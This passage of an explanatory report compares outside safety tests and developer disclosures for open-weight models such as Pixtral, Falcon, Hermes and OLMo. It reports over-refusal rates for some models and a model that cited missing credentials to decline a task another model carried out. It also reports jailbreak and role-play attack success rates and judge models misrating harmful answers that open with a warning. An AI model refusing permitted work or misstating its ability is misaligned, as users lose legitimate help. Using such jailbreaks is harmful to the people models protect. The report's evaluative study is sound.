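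Thorn, however, told Euronews that it was not currently working with Mistral on any red teaming, although the two were in discussions. Mistral had made child-safety commitments with Thorn the year before, so its spokesperson may have been referring to that wider partnership. The spokesperson did not dispute Enkrypt AI's results.

### Did other testers find the same with Pixtral?

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, also tested Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, but with different prompts. This is not an academic study either, since all three work for Appen, which supplies training data and human evaluation to AI developers. Its design is much easier to follow, though. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half text only and half with an image. The researchers gave the prompts to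 four models and later to those models' successors. Annotators who didn't know which model had written an answer rated its harmfulness on a five-point scale, producing 82,256 ratings.

| Model | Attack success, text only | Attack success, with image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 72% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | under 3% | under 3% |
| **Successors** | | |
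| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–20% | 19–20% |

These numbers need some caution. The paper states that text-only prompts worked better against every model in the first round, but the rows for Pixtral 12B, Qwen VL Plus and GPT-4o contradict this, so the two columns may be swapped in those rows. It also reports that attack success against the GPT models rose by 8% between rounds, whereas the rates in the table imply a rise of about 21 percentage points. Neither problem affects the order of the model families. Pixtral was the most vulnerable in both rounds and Claude the least, partly because Claude refused so often.

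The table also shows that comparing Mistral's and OpenAI's rates by ratio can overstate Mistral's progress. With images, Pixtral 12B's rate was about 11 times GPT-4o's, but Pixtral Large's was less than twice GPT-5's. The ratio fell mostly because GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, and half of the attacks with images still worked on Pixtral Large.

### The governments' anonymous result

Government institutes have also tested a Mistral model, but they did not publish its score under its name. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 by institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The test covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks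 in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts, but the testers used only part of it in some languages. An automatic judge labelled the answers and human annotators then checked them. The human label took precedence.

"Model A" gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and "Model B" 73.7%. Model B could be Mistral's, but this is only a guess, based on the fact that more than half of the prompts came from AILuminate, where a smaller Gemma 2 model earned a better grade than Mistral Large without its filter. There is also some doubt about which Mistral model the institutes used. The report describes both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2 but not Mistral Large 24.11, which has 123 billion.

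The remaining 26.3% of Model B's answers were not all dangerous, because an answer had to be relevant as well as safe to count as acceptable, and the models sometimes produced gibberish in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five areas.

The automatic judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 8.3% in French. The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often rated these answers acceptable. The Pixtral answers that Enkrypt AI published follow this pattern, so a study that uses a language model to score answers may make a model like Pixtral look safer than it is.

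The exercise took place in February 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a review published in November 2026, counted three joint exercises by this network of institutes. The last was in July 2025, and the review found no later published exercise.

### Falcon and other small developers' models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, provide the best recent figures for Falcon. The two researchers, at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, ran 21 open-weight models on their own hardware, so their results describe what someone gets by downloading a model and using it without a separate filter. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, a test built from harmless prompts that look dangerous together with toxic ones, five of the models scored as follows:

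| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B (United Arab Emirates) | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B (United States) | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (China) | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (China) | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B (India) | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Falcon3 behaved much like Meta's safety-tuned Llama. The judge, another Llama model, detected no unsafe answers from Falcon3, which refused nearly one in ten harmless prompts. Whatever its developer did or didn't disclose, one would not expect these results from a model without any safety tuning. However, the finding of no unsafe answers depends on the judge. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared it with a second judge, the two sets of ratings matched closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful answers.

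A small developer's model can evidently refuse many prompts and still be unsafe. Airavata, a model for Hindi speakers, refused two in five harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten toxic ones. On ToxiGen, a separate test of hateful language about social groups, it gave unsafe answers to 9% of the toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in the study.

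Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless questions and how often it answered harmful ones, so a deployer can't use one to predict the other. Qwen-2.5-7B made few errors of either kind, which shows that a small model can keep both low, at least on prompts like these. The researchers also tested a Mistral model but left it out of their summary of representative results.

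### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Test results for Mistral's text models differ depending on whether the tester asks plainly or tries to get around refusals. *Evaluating Mistral 7B Instruct Jailbreak Vulnerabilities*, an academic study, tested the third version of Mistral 7B Instruct with 3,200 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks. On average, 74.2% succeeded. The rate was 91.0% for privacy violations and 87.5% for child abuse content. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if at least two of three classifiers found no refusal in the answer. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker, so the share of dangerous answers was probably somewhat lower.

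Mistral's newer models do much better with plain harmful requests. *Hannibal Mistral*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, used 30 prompts from StrongREJECT, one of the public tests that Mistral later used for Large 4. The December 2025 version of Ministral 8B refused 23 of them (77%). Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, both from spring 2026, refused 28 or 29 (93% or 97%), about the same as models of similar size from other developers. With so few prompts, 28 refusals is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 98%. The low figure for Ministral has some outside support, since the post cites a Microsoft test in which the same model gave harmful answers to 30.5% of plain requests.

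The same study found that a simple role-play framing made every Mistral model it tested far more likely to comply, while most of the comparison models barely changed. Most of the tests described here use single prompts, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that longer conversations may reveal weaknesses that single prompts do not.

Mistral's models can also refuse too much. *aiXamine* (2025) ran several over-refusal tests on many models and singled out an earlier Ministral 8B as one of the open models with notably low scores, meaning it tended to refuse valid queries. Mensch's description of a model that answers anything and waits for the developer's instructions doesn't fit this one very well.

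Together, the results suggest that Mistral has considerably improved its models' default behaviour since 2023, but mainly in response to direct harmful requests. A company that offers one of the spring 2026 models to its own staff can probably rely on it to refuse most such requests. If the company opens the model to the public, it should expect some users to try to get around its refusals.

### No outside safety test of Large 4

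A web search and a news search on 4 December 2026, five weeks after Mistral published the weights of Large 4, found no outside safety test of the model. The only refusal rate is Mistral's own figure of 96.6%, which its release post defines as an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public tests.

Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* asked the October preview to program an animated drawing, write a faultless text in French, analyse a financial document and find flaws planted in code. Mistral's release post quotes the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. These tests measured the model's capabilities and don't show how it responds when someone asks for help with a crime.

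Five weeks is a short time for academic work, and running a model with a trillion parameters takes expensive hardware. Testing through Mistral's servers would be easier, but could end up testing the company's filter along with the model.

### When a score of zero means refusal

The independent cyber tests by Artificial Analysis come closest to a safety comparison, but they are easy to misread. On CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether models can reproduce software flaws, Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. If these scores measured ability, the two closed models would be almost unable to do the task.

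A benchmark of this kind counts solved tasks and divides by all tasks, so a refusal scores the same as a failed attempt. In effect:

score = share of tasks attempted × share of attempted tasks solved

Suppose one model attempts all 100 tasks and solves 50, while a second refuses 80 and solves 18 of the remaining 20. The second model scores 18% against the first's 50%, even though it solved 90% of the tasks it attempted. The tasks it accepted may have been easier, so 90% isn't a fair estimate of its ability either. A model that refuses every task scores zero, regardless of how many it could have solved.

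Refusal is a much more likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's low score than a lack of skill. Artificial Analysis marks both closed models as having declined some tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model from the same company, scored 78% on the same test. Luna is weaker in general, with 38 points on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index against Astra's 53, and OpenAI's flagship is unlikely to lack a skill that its budget model has. If Astra had matched Luna's 78%, its average across the three cyber tests would have been 59 instead of 33, higher than any model's in the published table. There is no similar comparison for Claude Opus 5.5, but it did better than Large 4 on both of the other tests.

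The reason a model gives for refusing isn't a reliable guide to what it can do. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which one model declined a task, citing a lack of credentials, while a sibling model tuned for cyber work carried it out. In the study of jailbreaks on Mistral 7B, about half of the refusals claimed that the model *could* not help, rather than that it *should* not.

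Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to refusal. In the Booz Allen tests, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models on its own, but rivalled the leader when the testers connected it to software that supplies hacking tools and keeps it on task.

For a closed model, a near-zero score measures what customers can get from the service. It may be good evidence of the company's safeguards but almost no evidence of how dangerous the model would be if someone got around them. Anyone with enough hardware can now download Large 4 and use the ability that its 82% score measures.

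### From unsafe answers to harm

All of these studies measure answers to prompts, but whether an answer leads to harm also depends on other factors, which matter more for some subjects than others. One of Enkrypt AI's prompts asked how to make the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. Reviewers judged the quality and relevance of the answers and whether they broke a policy, but the report describes no check by a chemist or in a laboratory that the advice would work. An attacker would still need the materials, the skill and better advice than is already published. A script for grooming a child can be used without any of these, and sexual text about children can itself be illegal. A 68% success rate is therefore more worrying for prompts about child sexual exploitation than it would be for prompts about chemical weapons.

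The prompts also don't closely match what people ask. MLCommons warns that results on its own test vary considerably from actual behaviour. The number of unsafe answers also depends on how many attacks a model receives. A model that fails on 68% of attacks but receives only 10 gives about 7 unsafe answers, while one that fails on 1% and receives 1,000 gives 10. OpenAI and Anthropic can estimate how many attacks reach their servers, but nobody can count the attacks on copies of Pixtral or Large 4 that people run on their own machines.

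## What did Falcon and other smaller developers disclose?

Falcon models did surprisingly well in outside tests. Falcon 40B gave one unsafe answer in 200 on SimpleSafetyTests, and Al Hasan and Biswas found no unsafe answers from Falcon3-7B on OR-Bench. Their developer, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research institute in Abu Dhabi, has published a good deal about how it collects training data but very little about whether or how it teaches its models to refuse.

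### Falcon 40B and 180B

TII released Falcon 40B in the spring of 2023 and Falcon 180B in early September, about three weeks before Mistral 7B. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes how TII built the base models and leaves "further downstream finetuning and alignment" to future work. It calls the chat versions "lightly tuned" demonstrations, much as Mistral called its first instruct model a quick demonstration.

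TII tuned its Falcon chat models lightly. The model card *Falcon-40B-Instruct* reports fine-tuning on 150 million tokens from Baize, a public dataset, mixed with 5% ordinary web text. TII had trained the base model on 1,000 billion tokens, about 6,700 for every token of Baize data. *Falcon-180B-Chat*, the card for the larger chat model, lists three public fine-tuning datasets: UltraChat, Platypus and Airoboros.

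Anyone can look these datasets up, so TII disclosed something that Mistral did not. Baize consists of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, and ChatGPT also generated the dialogues in UltraChat. Falcon may therefore have picked up some refusals second-hand, as Mistral 7B Instruct perhaps did. That would help explain Falcon's low failure rate on SimpleSafetyTests, as would the short answers that Meta's researchers noticed. Neither explanation requires TII to have decided that Falcon should refuse anything. Someone could check the first by searching Baize for refusals and counting how many concern dangerous requests.

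Almazrouei and colleagues tested the base models on 18 language tasks and one programming task, none of which measures how a model responds to a harmful request. Their model card includes only one safety-related measurement, of toxicity in the training data, and they acknowledged that it did not cover social bias or harmfulness.

Falcon's developers left further safety work to deployers, whom they "strongly" recommended put adequate guardrails in place and test for bias and harm specific to the intended use before deployment. They also suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback might make the models more robust to adversarial queries, but did not report trying it.

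This is sensible advice, but it comes with no guardrail prompt, recommended classifier or list of test questions. Mistral, by contrast, gave deployers a four-sentence prompt they could paste in. The cards for the chat models are also a little contradictory. TII advertised Falcon-180B-Chat to people looking for a "ready-to-use" chat model, but further down the same page it ruled out production use without an adequate assessment of risks.

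### Filtering web pages is not safety tuning

Most of the text that TII used to train these models came from RefinedWeb, an English dataset of about five trillion tokens that it extracted from a public archive of the web. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe how they removed fraudulent and adult sites, a group that included violent and gambling sites as well as pornography. They used two rules:

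1. They discarded any page whose domain appeared on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains.
2. They gave each remaining web address a score for suspicious words, with more weight on the more severe ones.

Both rules check a page's address and ignore its text. Suppose the archive contains a page from a pornographic site, a hospital page about breast cancer and a post on an ordinary chemistry forum that explains how to make an explosive. The filter removes the first page if its domain is on the list. It keeps the hospital page, which a crude filter for sexual words might have removed. It also keeps the chemistry post, because nothing in the address indicates what the post contains.

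Penedo and colleagues filtered so lightly for several reasons. They found that common blocklists wrongly included popular blogging platforms, and that word-based rules could easily block medical and legal pages. Except to identify the language, they avoided machine-learning filters because these can introduce biases. They also needed a dataset of three to six trillion tokens. When they ran their pipeline on C4, an older web dataset filtered with a strict list of banned words, small models trained on the result scored 56.4% on a set of benchmarks, against 56.2% for RefinedWeb. The stricter word filter evidently did no harm on those tasks, but C4's filter and their pipeline together removed too much text for a dataset of the size they needed.

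To check the result, Falcon's developers scored documents with Perspective API, a tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. RefinedWeb scored about as toxic as The Pile, a widely used collection of web pages, books and papers. This comparison can't show much about dangerous content, since a post containing dangerous chemistry instructions could be polite.

Removing web pages changes the text a model learns from, while safety tuning changes how it responds to requests, and a developer can do either without the other. Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's training data and then trained the chat model to refuse, while TII removed adult sites and reported no refusal training. Even a much better pornography filter would not have taught Falcon how to respond when someone asks how to poison a neighbour.

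TII deserves credit for publishing a 600-billion-token extract of RefinedWeb, and Penedo and colleagues encouraged others to study its biases. Outsiders can search the extract for instructions on making weapons, which they can't do with Mistral 7B's training data.

### Falcon 2 and Falcon 3

TII released the two smaller 2023 models under Apache 2.0 but gave Falcon 180B its own licence with restrictions on irresponsible use. It also restricted the use of Falcon 2, whose licence adapts Apache 2.0 and includes an acceptable use policy, according to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024). Mistral's first licence contained no such restrictions.

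The clearest sign of safety tuning comes from Falcon 3, which TII released in December 2024, a few months after signing international safety commitments in Seoul. In the model card for Falcon3-7B-Instruct, TII reports post-training the model on 1.2 million samples covering science, conversation, programming, function calls and safety. The use of safety data fits the results from Al Hasan and Biswas.

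A deployer can't tell from the single word "safety" how many examples were used or what they contained. There could be a few thousand or several hundred thousand. They might include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, which help a model learn the difference, or only dangerous requests followed by refusals. The card's benchmark table covers mathematics, reasoning, common sense, tool use and programming, but not safety.

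TII also dropped its warnings from the Falcon 3 model card, which has no section on risks and does not repeat the 2023 advice to develop guardrails. The earlier warnings came with models that TII had barely tuned. Falcon 3 refused reliably, so it is probably still the better choice for people who don't read model cards.

### Falcon-H1 and the releases of 2026

Falcon-H1, a hybrid of the usual transformer design and a faster alternative called Mamba, followed in 2025 in sizes from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. The technical report *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning the chat models first on sample answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its main results cover knowledge, mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and languages. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, is the closest of these to a safety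 test, but a model can do well on it and still give useful instructions for a burglary.

In January 2026 TII built a reasoning model, Falcon H1R 7B, on top of the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1. In the press release, TII (2026) highlighted scores of 88.1% on a mathematics competition and 68.6% on programming and agent tasks, along with speeds of up to 1,500 tokens per second per graphics processor. It referred readers to a technical report on training strategies and reasoning benchmarks. A senior official called the model an example of "open and responsible AI", but the headline results measure only ability and speed.

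A deployer shouldn't assume that H1R refuses as reliably as Falcon3 did. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek built from a Qwen base gave unsafe answers far more often than Qwen's own chat model of the same size. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning training may not explain the whole gap, but the result suggests that a developer who retrains a model for reasoning needs to test its refusals again.

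Users of H1R must also follow an acceptable use policy that TII can update at any time, according to The Decoder's *Abu Dhabi's TII claims its Falcon H1R 7B reasoning model matches rivals*. TII can therefore forbid a new kind of misuse after release, but it can't make copies that users have already downloaded refuse it.

TII's other releases this year concentrate on Arabic. It launched Falcon-H1 Arabic in three sizes on the same day as H1R. TII (2026) reported that the largest averaged 75.36% on a leaderboard of Arabic language tasks, ahead of some models with more than twice as many parameters. Falcon-Emirati followed in October, and Alsuwaidi (2026) presented it in *Falcon-Emirati* as a model that learns "the Dialect, the Culture, and the Nuance". It has 7 billion parameters, and TII designed it to understand Emirati vocabulary, idioms and cultural context, according to Al-Ittihad's *الابتكار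 التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

A model that has learned to refuse threats in English or formal Arabic may not recognise one in Emirati slang, and may mistake a harmless idiom for a threat. The most useful safety disclosure for Falcon-Emirati would be its results on both the safe and the unsafe questions in a version of XSTest that native speakers had written in the dialect.

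Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, told Computer Weekly that releasing Falcon openly supports transparency and encourages responsible adoption. The article, *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, adds that open release lets the community test the models extensively. Community testing did produce the best published figures on how often Falcon 3 refuses, but that study, by Al Hasan and Biswas, appeared more than a year after the model's release.

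### Borrowed safety data: MPT

MosaicML, an American start-up, released its MPT-7B models in May 2023, around the same time as Falcon 40B. It fine-tuned MPT-7B-Instruct on two public datasets. One was Dolly-15k, a set of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The other was a filtered portion of Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers, some of them to deliberately hostile prompts.

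This was a cheap way to get some safety tuning, and MosaicML said openly where the data came from. But Anthropic had warned on its dataset page that the data were meant for training a model to score answers, and that training a chatbot directly on them would probably produce a harmful one. Annotators only had to choose the better of two answers, so if both explained how to steal a car, the preferred answer did too. MosaicML's filtering may have caught such cases, but the company published no safety results for the model, so there is no easy way to tell.

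MosaicML warned in its model cards that the MPT models might produce "lewd, biased or otherwise offensive outputs". It told users not to use the base model to interact with people without further guardrails. TII met roughly the same standard in 2023.

### Refusals removed on purpose: Zephyr and Hermes

A small team at Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B-β in October 2023. The team trained it from Mistral's base model and used UltraChat, one of the datasets TII had used for Falcon-180B-Chat. In the model card, the team explains that removing the built-in alignment from its datasets raised the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful. The team adds that the model is therefore likely to produce problematic text when prompted to, and that people should use it only for education and research.

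MT-Bench contains no harmful requests, so never refusing doesn't lower a model's score. A team that picks its training data by MT-Bench score will therefore tend to remove refusals, whether or not it has any view on safety. Zephyr's developers noticed and disclosed this. Some caution evidently survived the filtering, since the model did better on SimpleSafetyTests than Mistral 7B Instruct.

Nous Research, an American group, holds as a principle that its models should rarely refuse requests. It has trained its Hermes models mostly from Meta's base models. In the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang argue that refusing on moral grounds can make sense for a complete system that contains a language model, but not for the model itself. They write, "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". This is close to Arthur Mensch's position in October 2023,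 though Nous has kept to it more consistently than Mistral.

Nous went further with Hermes 4 in 2025 by publishing results from RefusalBench, its own collection of requests that chat models typically refuse. A model scores higher by answering more of them. Hermes 4 scored about 57% in its reasoning mode, while GPT-4o scored under 20%. Nous objects to refusals in general but evidently wanted some, because it reversed the scoring for three subjects, including harm to children and suicide, so that a refusal counted as the right answer.

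RefusalBench is an odd safety disclosure because Nous presents as an achievement what another developer would report as a failure. The score still helps deployers know what to expect. For example, someone building a homework helper can see from it that Hermes 4 is a poor choice without a separate filter.

### Silence: DBRX

Databricks, which bought MosaicML in 2023, released DBRX in March 2024. The model has 132 billion parameters, and its licence restricts harmful uses. In the model card, Databricks reports results on more than 30 tasks in six categories, which include world knowledge, reading comprehension and programming but not safety. It also warns that the model may produce inaccurate, biased or offensive text, and recommends that anyone who uses or fine-tunes it do additional safety testing for their own application.

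The word "additional" suggests that Databricks had done some testing itself, but the card gives no results and doesn't describe training the model to refuse harmful requests. DBRX Instruct may well have had careful safety tuning. Databricks had reason to do it, because its earlier model, Dolly v2, had done badly on SimpleSafetyTests.

Neither the DBRX card nor the Hermes card reports how many attacks the model resists, but Nous explained its choice for Hermes, so anyone who disagrees can use another model. A deployer who chose DBRX had no way to know whether the model was permissive by design, cautious by design or somewhere in between by accident, which makes Hermes easier for that deployer to use safely.

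### OLMo: the recipe as well as the result

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. But its early chat models were not especially safe, and MLCommons gave one of them its lowest grade, Poor.

Ai2 changed its approach with OLMo 2, which it released in November 2024 and tuned with a recipe called Tülu 3. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes about 940,000 training examples, of which roughly 111,000, or 12%, come from three safety datasets. Many of these safety examples are not refusals. They include harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with helpful answers, so that the model learns to explain how to kill a Python process but still refuses to help kill a person.

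Ai2 tested the tuned models on six safety benchmarks covering plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and over-refusal (measured with XSTest). Its earlier OLMo 7B chat models averaged around 50 out of 100 on these tests. OLMo 2 averaged over 80, while Mistral's Ministral 8B, a slightly larger model, averaged in the fifties. These are Ai2's own measurements, and a developer tends to do well on the tests it has used to guide its work. But the training data are public, so another team can repeat the training without the safety examples.

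Lambert and colleagues ran that experiment. Without the safety examples, the model's safety scores fell sharply and its other skills stayed about the same. This seems to contradict the Zephyr team's finding that less alignment made their model more helpful. The difference may lie in the data. Zephyr's team removed refusals and moralising that ChatGPT had happened to produce, whereas Ai2 added examples that researchers had designed to teach a distinction. The two teams also measured different things, and Ai2's tests of mathematics and knowledge would not detect a preachy tone.

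### Apertus and Command A

Apertus is a public project by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. The developers trained them on up to 4,096 graphics processors, the same number TII used for Falcon 180B, so their resources were small only compared with those of the largest companies.

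Like TII, they started with web data, but they filtered it by content as well as by address. They used classifiers to remove the most toxic documents in several languages, took out some kinds of personal data, and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI crawlers. They then trained the chat models on preferences that drew on a charter of Swiss values, and their technical report covers tests of bias, toxicity and responses to harmful requests. They also gave deployers an unusually concrete instruction to download and apply an updated output filter every six months, so that the model stops repeating personal data that people have asked the project to remove. This partly addresses the problem that nobody can recall open weights, but only for deployers who install the filter.

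In March 2025, the Canadian company Cohere published the weights of Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses, for non-commercial use. Cohere trained the model to work in two safety modes, which a deployer selects through the system prompt. The default "contextual" mode allows a wide range of subjects but rejects harmful or illegal suggestions. The "strict" mode avoids sensitive topics altogether, including violence, sex and profanity.

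Mistral's guardrail prompt also lets a deployer adjust the model without retraining it. Cohere, however, trained Command A to recognize its safety modes, and the default mode keeps some protections in place for deployers who don't choose one. The safety section of Cohere's technical report on Command A covers both harmful requests and over-refusal, so readers can see how much the model's caution leads it to refuse harmless requests.

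| Model | Safety tuning disclosed | Safety tests published by the developer | Advice to deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B and 180B chat (2023) | None; named public chat datasets | None on the models; toxicity of training data only | Build guardrails; test for bias and harm |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct (2024) | "Safety" data, amount not given | None in the model card | No safety advice in the model card |
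| MPT-7B-Instruct (2023) | Part of Anthropic's harmlessness data | None in the model card | Warning about offensive output |
| Zephyr-7B-β (2023) | Alignment deliberately removed from the data | None in the model card | Use only for education and research |
| DBRX Instruct (2024) | Not described | None in the model card | Do additional safety testing |
| Hermes 4 (2025) | Few refusals, by design | RefusalBench, about 57% (higher means fewer refusals) | Put safeguards in the surrounding system |
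| OLMo 2 (2024) | About 12% of tuning examples, all public | Six benchmarks, average over 80 out of 100 | Data and code available for retraining |
| Apertus (2025) | Content filtering and preference training | Bias, toxicity and harmful requests | Update the output filter every six months |
| Command A (2025) | Two trained safety modes | Harmful requests and over-refusal | Choose the mode that suits the use |

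## Do the reasons given for minimal safety tuning hold?

A developer might do little safety tuning because it wants users to set their own limits, because it is in a hurry, or because it can't afford more. Mistral has argued publicly for user control since it announced its first model, and Nous Research makes much the same argument for its Hermes models. Mistral gave neither speed nor cost as a reason in its founding post, so both are inferred from how fast the company worked and how much money it had. 404 Media inferred another motive, writing that it was hard not to read the release of Mistral 7B as "an ideological statement".

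### The argument for user control

Mistral AI set out its case for openness in a founding post, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (27 September 2023). The company wrote that the provider of a closed model fully controls what it generates, while developers who hold the weights can customise "the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire". It also presented open development as the surest way to fight censorship and bias.

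Arthur Mensch went further at a conference in early October, when he said that the missing safeguards were no mistake and held the maker of the application responsible for safe distribution. In December he described Mistral's approach as "open, responsible, and decentralized", according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, a profile of the company. Combined with what other people said in defence of the release, these statements make an argument with four premises:

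1. No single policy on refusals suits every use of a model.
2. The deployer knows who the users are and what they need, and the developer doesn't.
3. Safety tuning makes a model less useful, because the model also refuses harmless requests.
4. Anyone can retrain downloaded weights, so the developer's refusals protect very little.

If these reasons all hold, a developer should release a model that answers everything and leave restrictions to deployers. Mistral and Mensch made the arguments about policy and context. The complaint about usefulness came mostly from Llama 2 users, and Slashdot commenters made the point about retraining.

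### Does one policy fit every use?

Mistral's best argument for minimal safety tuning comes from cyber defence. In its October 2026 announcement, *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, the company argued that a provider's refusals "can block legitimate vulnerability research and incident response". It wanted organisations to do this work under their own policies. It added that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models, so defenders need equally capable systems that don't refuse. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, made the same point in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*.

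The near-zero scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E suggest that some closed models do refuse security work. But not all of them do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna came close to Large 4's score on the same test, and Tom's Hardware lists Grok 4.7 at 74%. A security team whose requests Astra refused could have switched to Luna, which is cheaper and from the same company.

Mistral's other argument was about losing access to a model during an incident. Mensch had raised a similar worry before a French commission of inquiry in May 2026, as The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reported. He thought the French army should not let Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, scan its code, because the resulting dependency would be almost impossible to reverse. In early June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos, and the company took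 the model offline, according to an AFP report in La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. The government lifted the ban at the end of the month. These events gave Mensch's worry some support, because a European organisation that depended on Mythos would have had no say in these decisions.

This is a good argument for open weights, but it has little to do with safety tuning. Once an organisation holds a copy of a model, nobody can switch it off, whether or not the developer trained it to refuse. The Swiss model Apertus is both downloadable and safety-tuned. Much of Mensch's case in 2026 has the same limitation. In a LinkedIn post he warned companies that sellers of closed models learn about their customers' business processes from the data the sellers store. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*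 called his arguments valid but noted that they serve his business. Even if he is right, a company could keep its data in-house with a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

Deployers disagree about some refusals, including those on security research, medical advice and violent fiction, but much less about others. Almost any application should refuse the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, and even Nous Research wanted Hermes 4 to refuse some subjects. Mistral itself now advertises a high refusal rate for Large 4. The differences between deployers are a reason to keep the list of built-in refusals short, but not to drop it, and perhaps to offer adjustable settings for the rest, as Cohere does with Command A.

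A model released without safety tuning still has, in effect, a policy on what to refuse. The first Mistral 7B Instruct declined to help someone beat his wife but explained how to attack a stranger. Mistral probably didn't choose this distinction, and no deployer would have asked for it.

### Does the deployer know better?

A deployer usually knows its users better than the developer does. A school and a company that tests network security may run the same weights, and only they know whether their users are children or adults.

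Mistral used this argument in 2026 to dispute a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that rates AI companies twice a year on how they manage risks. A panel of seven researchers and governance specialists had placed Mistral last of nine companies. Mistral told AFP that the method suited closed models and penalised open-weight ones. It said businesses using open-weight models decide how to calibrate and deploy them, and can build the safety controls their context requires.

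La Gazette France noted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models. They came eighth, sixth and fifth, so open weights alone can't explain Mistral's last place. The ranking is an imperfect measure of safety practices, though, because the panel relied on public data and information the companies supplied. A company that does careful work but publishes little of it would probably score badly.

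Knowing the users also doesn't tell a deployer how the model behaves. A logistics firm that connected a model to its booking system would know its warehouses and customers, but not which kinds of request get past the model's refusals or what the model does when a tool returns an error. The developer may have seen both in testing.

Mensch has made a similar point. In a television interview on 29 September 2026, he accused unnamed rivals of using the safety debate to hide their negligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic*. He accepted that the risks exist and said that a system's behaviour becomes hard to predict when it has many tools and can act by itself. He called for monitoring, containment and continuous checks. If the people who trained a model find its behaviour hard to predict, a deployer who has never seen their test results must find it harder.

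The deployer is well placed to decide what a model should do, but often has trouble predicting its actual behaviour. A developer can respect the deployer's judgement and still build in some protection against unexpected behaviour.

### Does safety tuning make a model less useful?

There is some evidence that safety measures can lower a model's benchmark scores. Mistral's guardrail prompt lowered the instruct model's MT-Bench score by about a quarter of a point, and the Zephyr team raised its model's score by removing alignment from the training data. But the most relevant experiment had more encouraging results. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as Mistral 7B, measured the effect of adding a small number of safety examples to ordinary instruction data. Paul Röttger, who criticised Mistral's release, was a co-author.

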